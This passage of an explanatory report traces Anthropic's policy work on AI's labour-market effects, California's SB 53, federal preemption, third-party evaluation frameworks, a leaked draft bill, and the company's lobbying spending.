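Researchers can learn more by combining the Index with official statistics. Edlich and Slok (2026) did this for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management. They compared occupations that use Claude heavily with the rest, before and after AI use took off. Real wage growth in the heavy-use occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023, and low earners fared worst, but there was no detectable effect on employment. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise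 have followed the same trends, which is doubtful given the high inflation and unusual hiring after the pandemic. If the result holds, AI may be affecting pay before it affects the number of jobs.

### From the symposium to the Economic Policy Framework

In June 2025, Anthropic started the Economic Futures Program to look for the policy that Amodei said he didn't have. It planned to award 20 to 50 research grants of up to $50,000 each, Semafor reported. The programme's first public event was the Georgetown symposium that September, where Amodei asked how society could share the "immense wealth" that AI would create, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy.

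On 14 October Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) sorted proposals from the symposium and elsewhere into nine categories:

| Scenario | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Nearly any | Training grants for employers; tax relief for retraining; closing corporate tax loopholes; faster permits for data centres and power lines |
| Moderate job losses | Aid for workers displaced by AI; taxes on computing power or on AI output |
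| Fast, severe job losses | Public funds with stakes in AI; value-added taxes; new taxes such as a low-rate levy on business wealth |

Abigail Ball of American Compass, a conservative think tank, presented a proposal for a grant of $10,000 a year for employers who take on trainees. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center pointed out that a company can deduct the full cost of an AI system at once but faces limits on deducting the cost of training staff. Anthropic said the ideas were not necessarily its own positions. It already favoured faster permits, which would help it build data centres, but it also called for serious study of taxes that would reduce its revenue.

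In June 2026, Anthropic published its own positions in two policy frameworks, one on work and one on governing advanced AI. The first, the Economic Policy Framework, ties the government's response mainly to the unemployment rate (Anthropic, 2026).

At around 5% unemployment, Anthropic recommends measures such as training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain staff, and wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. It would also give more Americans investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies. At around 10%, the priority is longer unemployment benefits that start automatically. Anthropic would also support rules to slow the pace at which firms replace workers, as long as they apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors.

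Nine months after the forum, Anthropic had recommended policies for milder scenarios but not for unemployment beyond any historical peak. For that scenario, it listed basic income, public investment funds and several new taxes, but wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Its executives talked about this scenario most, and it would be the most likely result of a country of geniuses.

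Taxes on AI itself also now appear only in the Framework's most severe case, whereas in October 2025 Anthropic listed them under moderate job losses. The company does say it is willing to pay its "fair share".

Anthropic committed $10 million to the Economic Futures Program in autumn 2025, then another $350 million with the Framework. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* divides the larger sum into $200 million for research on promising policies and $150 million for a fellowship for people early in their careers. This is a lot for research, but one proposal on the October list, modelled on existing aid for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, would cost about $700 million a year even at its initial size.

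### The labour market in late 2026

Fourteen months after the forum, the national figures looked closer to Johnston's view than to Amodei's. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data centre construction and the accompanying stock market boom had together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The Federal Reserve already considered the economy to be at full employment. Furman saw signs of higher productivity from AI but called them "debatable and not large". So far, building and investing in AI have probably added more jobs than the technology has removed.

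White-collar work looks worse. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The study found that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place", rather than losing jobs.

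AI is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. April 2023 was less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, too early for many firms to have reorganised their work around AI. As a rough check using Johnston's arithmetic, the gap is nearly 1% of the roughly 160 million US jobs, so AI would need to have raised output per worker by about 1% to account for all of it, double Furman's July estimate. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation among the main partners of RAISE US, though its backers have no obvious common interest in exaggerating the damage.

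The evidence is more consistent for people starting out. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% lower than usual in industries where AI use is widespread, but barely changed in the wider economy. Carollo and colleagues also found some effect on workers early in their careers, though the effects on the labour market as a whole were small and mixed. They expect most of the transition to come later.

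Anthropic's Framework is poorly suited to this pattern. A graduate who can't find a first job often takes a worse one or stays in education, and in either case doesn't count as unemployed. Someone who has never worked usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Anthropic proposes monthly payments that would cover new entrants who have searched for work without success, but it places these payments among the measures for 10% unemployment.

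## Transparency rules and Anthropic's wider work in Washington

Besides chip controls and help for people who lose their jobs, Amodei asked for "very basic guardrails" on AI companies, by which he meant disclosure. According to FedScoop, he said Anthropic always tests its models and reveals the tests, and that a "basic transparency requirement" wouldn't hamper innovation, as some other companies had suggested it would. Clark had been more specific a few days earlier, telling Axios that Congress should make AI companies publish how they assess safety and risk.

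Under a rule like this, the company chooses the tests, judges the results and decides when to release the model, while the government checks that it has published what it did. Amodei was not asking for licensing, under which a developer needs permission to build or sell a model. He was also not asking for compulsory tests by outsiders, or for an official or court with the power to block a release. If a company found that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the rule would let it publish that finding and release the model the same day, though bad publicity or the fear of lawsuits might stop it.

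Amodei later explained the choice in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Anthropic released in June 2026. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might become dangerous, but it was unclear what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Detailed rules risked creating pointless work while missing the main threats. Disclosure would at least produce evidence that lawmakers could use to write more precise laws later. This is a good argument for a first law, though it gets weaker as the evidence comes in.

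### What SB 53 requires

On 8 September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill close to what Amodei wanted from Congress. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back it, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill to regulate AI. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, two weeks after the forum, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) listed what these companies would have to do:

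- publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks
- publish a summary of their risk assessments before they deploy a powerful new model
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days
- give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally
- protect whistleblowers

A company can be fined for breaking the commitments in its own framework. This makes voluntary commitments legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones. Anthropic wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules.

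Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could tempt companies to reduce their safety work and disclosure. Most of the leading developers already published similar information, so the law would change little at first and would mainly stop them from cutting back. In December, Anthropic became the first major company to publish a compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote that much of the plan had evolved from practices it had followed for years.

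Clark told Axios that the company would prefer a federal law, but that in "a short timeline world", meaning one where very capable AI arrives soon, it had to try whatever options it had. If Congress takes several years to pass a law and very capable AI arrives in two, only a state law could be ready in time.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, raised the main objection a month after the forum. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*. A couple of days later he added that the company had consistently positioned itself as a foe of the Trump administration.

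Regulatory capture means that a company or industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The argument behind the charge is that much of the cost of complying with a safety law is the same for large and small companies. A developer with billions in revenue can pay for the lawyers and testers, but a new competitor may not be able to. The established company therefore gains from rules that look like a burden, and it can win support for them by frightening people about the technology. Anthropic partly fits this description, because its leaders often warn of catastrophe and SB 53 cost it little.

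Amodei (2025) replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also pointed out that tens of thousands of startups are Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". He answered the claim that state laws could hand China the lead by saying that the real risk was selling American chips to China.

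The exemption is a strong answer to concerns about small startups. It doesn't help a well-funded challenger that has just crossed the revenue line, but such a company can probably afford to publish a safety framework. The point about customers is weaker because it applies only to startups that build apps on Claude. Startups that train their own large models are competitors, and Anthropic could gain from rules that hurt only them.

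Anthropic's motives can only be inferred from indirect evidence. The charge would be more plausible if new developers gave up because of laws Anthropic had backed, or if Anthropic resisted rules that were expensive for itself. It would be less plausible if the company backed rules that cost it real money or significantly limited its freedom. SB 53 is a poor test because complying with it costs so little. A better test is a Massachusetts bill that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with Google and OpenAI over the bill, presumably as a supporter.

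The pattern of AI legislation across the states is consistent with influence by the industry as a whole. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. But legislators may also have chosen the modest bills because companies had shown that such rules were workable.

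Later events have undercut Sacks's charge of "fear-mongering." On its *Policy* page, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems, browsers and other software. The administration Sacks was defending then restricted two of the company's later models on security grounds.

### The dispute over preemption

Sacks and Anthropic also disagreed about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei objected that it offered no federal rules in exchange, and in June 2025 he proposed a national transparency standard instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate voted the moratorium down 99–1.

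Both sides said they preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws. They disagreed about how strong that standard must be and what states should be free to do until it exists. The argument for preemption is that developers release the same model everywhere, so fifty sets of rules multiply compliance costs, and the strictest large state can end up setting policy for the rest. The argument against it is that Congress may override state laws and then do nothing, or pass a weak law that states can't strengthen.

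In a study of past technologies, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that conflicting state laws had not usually been enough to justify federal preemption. The industry also had to form a national market, in which the savings from common rules outweighed the benefits of local choice. The market for the most advanced models probably meets that condition. But CSIS found that the same four measures for developers recur in American and international legislation, so conflicts between state laws are less of a problem for safety laws than for AI laws in general.

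After the moratorium failed, LawAI, a legal research organisation, calculated that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to pass a new one through the normal process, so Democrats can ask for real federal rules in return for their votes. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered such a deal in a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act.

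President Trump was also urging Congress to override state rules. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic asked lawmakers on 10 June not to override them without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. OpenAI had published its own federal plan about a week earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed that plan and found that OpenAI had worked out the preemption of state rules in far more detail than how to measure risks or who would assess them.

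### From disclosure to outside testing

By then Anthropic wanted much more than it had requested at the forum. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency laws, chip controls and data on AI's effects on labour "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". His main reason for going further was Mythos Preview, which had shown that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He now compared the regulation he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. He argued that AI models should have to pass technical tests and audits, and that government should block or reverse the release of those that fail.

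Anthropic (2026) published the details alongside the essay in its Advanced AI Framework. The framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Sacks has since argued that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily. The revenue and spending tests would exempt nearly all of them, but not a well-funded new company that exceeds the spending limit before it has any sales.

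These companies would have to assess four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, each company would also have to start hiring an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the company's most capable models, and publish a review.

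An evaluator who depends on a developer for work has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's suggested remedies include licensing evaluators, paying them from a common fund, and having the government rate them and assign the best ones at random. Developers still wouldn't need a licence.

Anthropic was less definite about blocking a model and offered lawmakers a range of options. Under one option, an agency could act only on specific grounds, such as a missing report, an evaluator without enough access, or a finding by the company or evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own opinion of the risk. If it had grounds, it could fine the company, forbid new releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggested that the agency might have to go to court, perhaps with temporary orders that lapse if a judge doesn't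 uphold them.

### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill was weaker than the framework in several places:

| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government standards, possibly licences | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | Several options, with or without a court | Only through a federal court, for an imminent risk |
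| State laws | Narrow preemption, in exchange for a rigorous federal law | Preemption on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

The Commerce Department would have had to prove its case to the court. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

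Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and were angry. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft required the judge to weigh the harm a blocking order could do to the developer and its users, but did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Because the draft also stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, Calvin thought it would probably make such orders harder to get than under existing law.

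Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, in which it asked that regulators be able to update their rules. Hashim said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

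Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework in legislative language, and that the draft did not include everything the company would like to become law. He promised to revise the wording on preemption so that states kept a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. On blocking, he said courts should act quickly in an emergency but the power needed safeguards against abuse. He said the damage thresholds came directly from California law.

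That last defence doesn't account for the thresholds' different purposes. In California they help define which risks a company has to write about, but in the draft they determined which dangers the government could stop, so they limited its power far more.

The worry about abuse is more reasonable, given the company's year of disputes with the Pentagon and the sudden restrictions on its models. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that officials might misuse the power but argued that they must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes can't be undone. The temporary orders in Anthropic's own framework would have largely satisfied both concerns.

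The draft is some evidence that Anthropic's interests shape its proposals, but it doesn't fit Sacks's theory very well. A company trying to drive out small rivals would want strict rules that only it could afford to follow. This draft would have been lenient with every developer, and it mainly protected large ones from the government.

Amodei took a harder line in his essays than his staff did in the draft. In September he had called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 7 December he said he had not read the leaked text and that his team had gone beyond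 its task by writing a complete document with overly broad preemption. He said the company's position had not changed, but congressional offices had received a bill with weaker requirements than he was proposing in public.

### Lobbying and political work

Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It had spent less than OpenAI in early 2025 but overtook it within a year:

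| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| First, 2026 | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| Second, 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the second quarter than Nvidia, its main opponent on chip exports. OpenAI and Anthropic were both still far behind Meta, which spent $5.99 million. POGO, a government watchdog, reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that AI companies' lobbying then jumped in the third quarter.

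Anthropic spent only part of its lobbying money on safety rules. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that in early 2026 the company's lobbyists also discussed defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the subjects of its fight with the Pentagon. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing as lobbying topics. The spending totals leave out donations to super PACs, so they may understate either company's efforts to influence policy.

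The forum was an early and friendly part of this effort, but much of what followed was an attempt to repair relations. Amodei met administration officials and a bipartisan group of senators on 4 December 2025 to mend relations with the White House, according to Jones (2025) in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. A company spokesperson stressed that Anthropic and Trump agreed on the importance of winning the AI race. The Pentagon issued its ultimatum less than three months after these meetings.

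Anthropic then planned a larger expansion than the one it had announced before the forum. It would triple its policy team and open a permanent Washington office in spring 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*. Heck, who had spoken at the forum, became head of public policy. Clark moved to run the Anthropic Institute, a new research group that studies AI's effects on society and the economy.

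By early July 2026 the company had also held an event under the Futures Forum name at Parliament House in Canberra, where Amodei spoke to about 150 people, fewer than a third of the audience at Union Station. This time he shared the stage with someone from outside the company, Aruna Sathanapally of the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank. He sounded less sure about what to do than he had in Washington. "So we have to act, but we're not sure how to act," he said, according to Capital Brief.

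In October 2026 Anthropic was hiring someone to run a "presidential engagement" programme for the 2028 election. The team would teach candidates of both parties about AI, help the company's leaders with political strategy and manage its political funding. OpenAI was also recruiting, but for a more ordinary job leading its work with Congress. In *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election* (Forlini, 2026), Bruce Freed of the non-partisan Center for Political Accountability said he had not seen such formal engagement before. He read it as an attempt at "shaping or staving off" regulation. Anthropic has repeatedly asked for rules, so "shaping" fits its record better, but the leaked draft makes "staving off" harder to dismiss.
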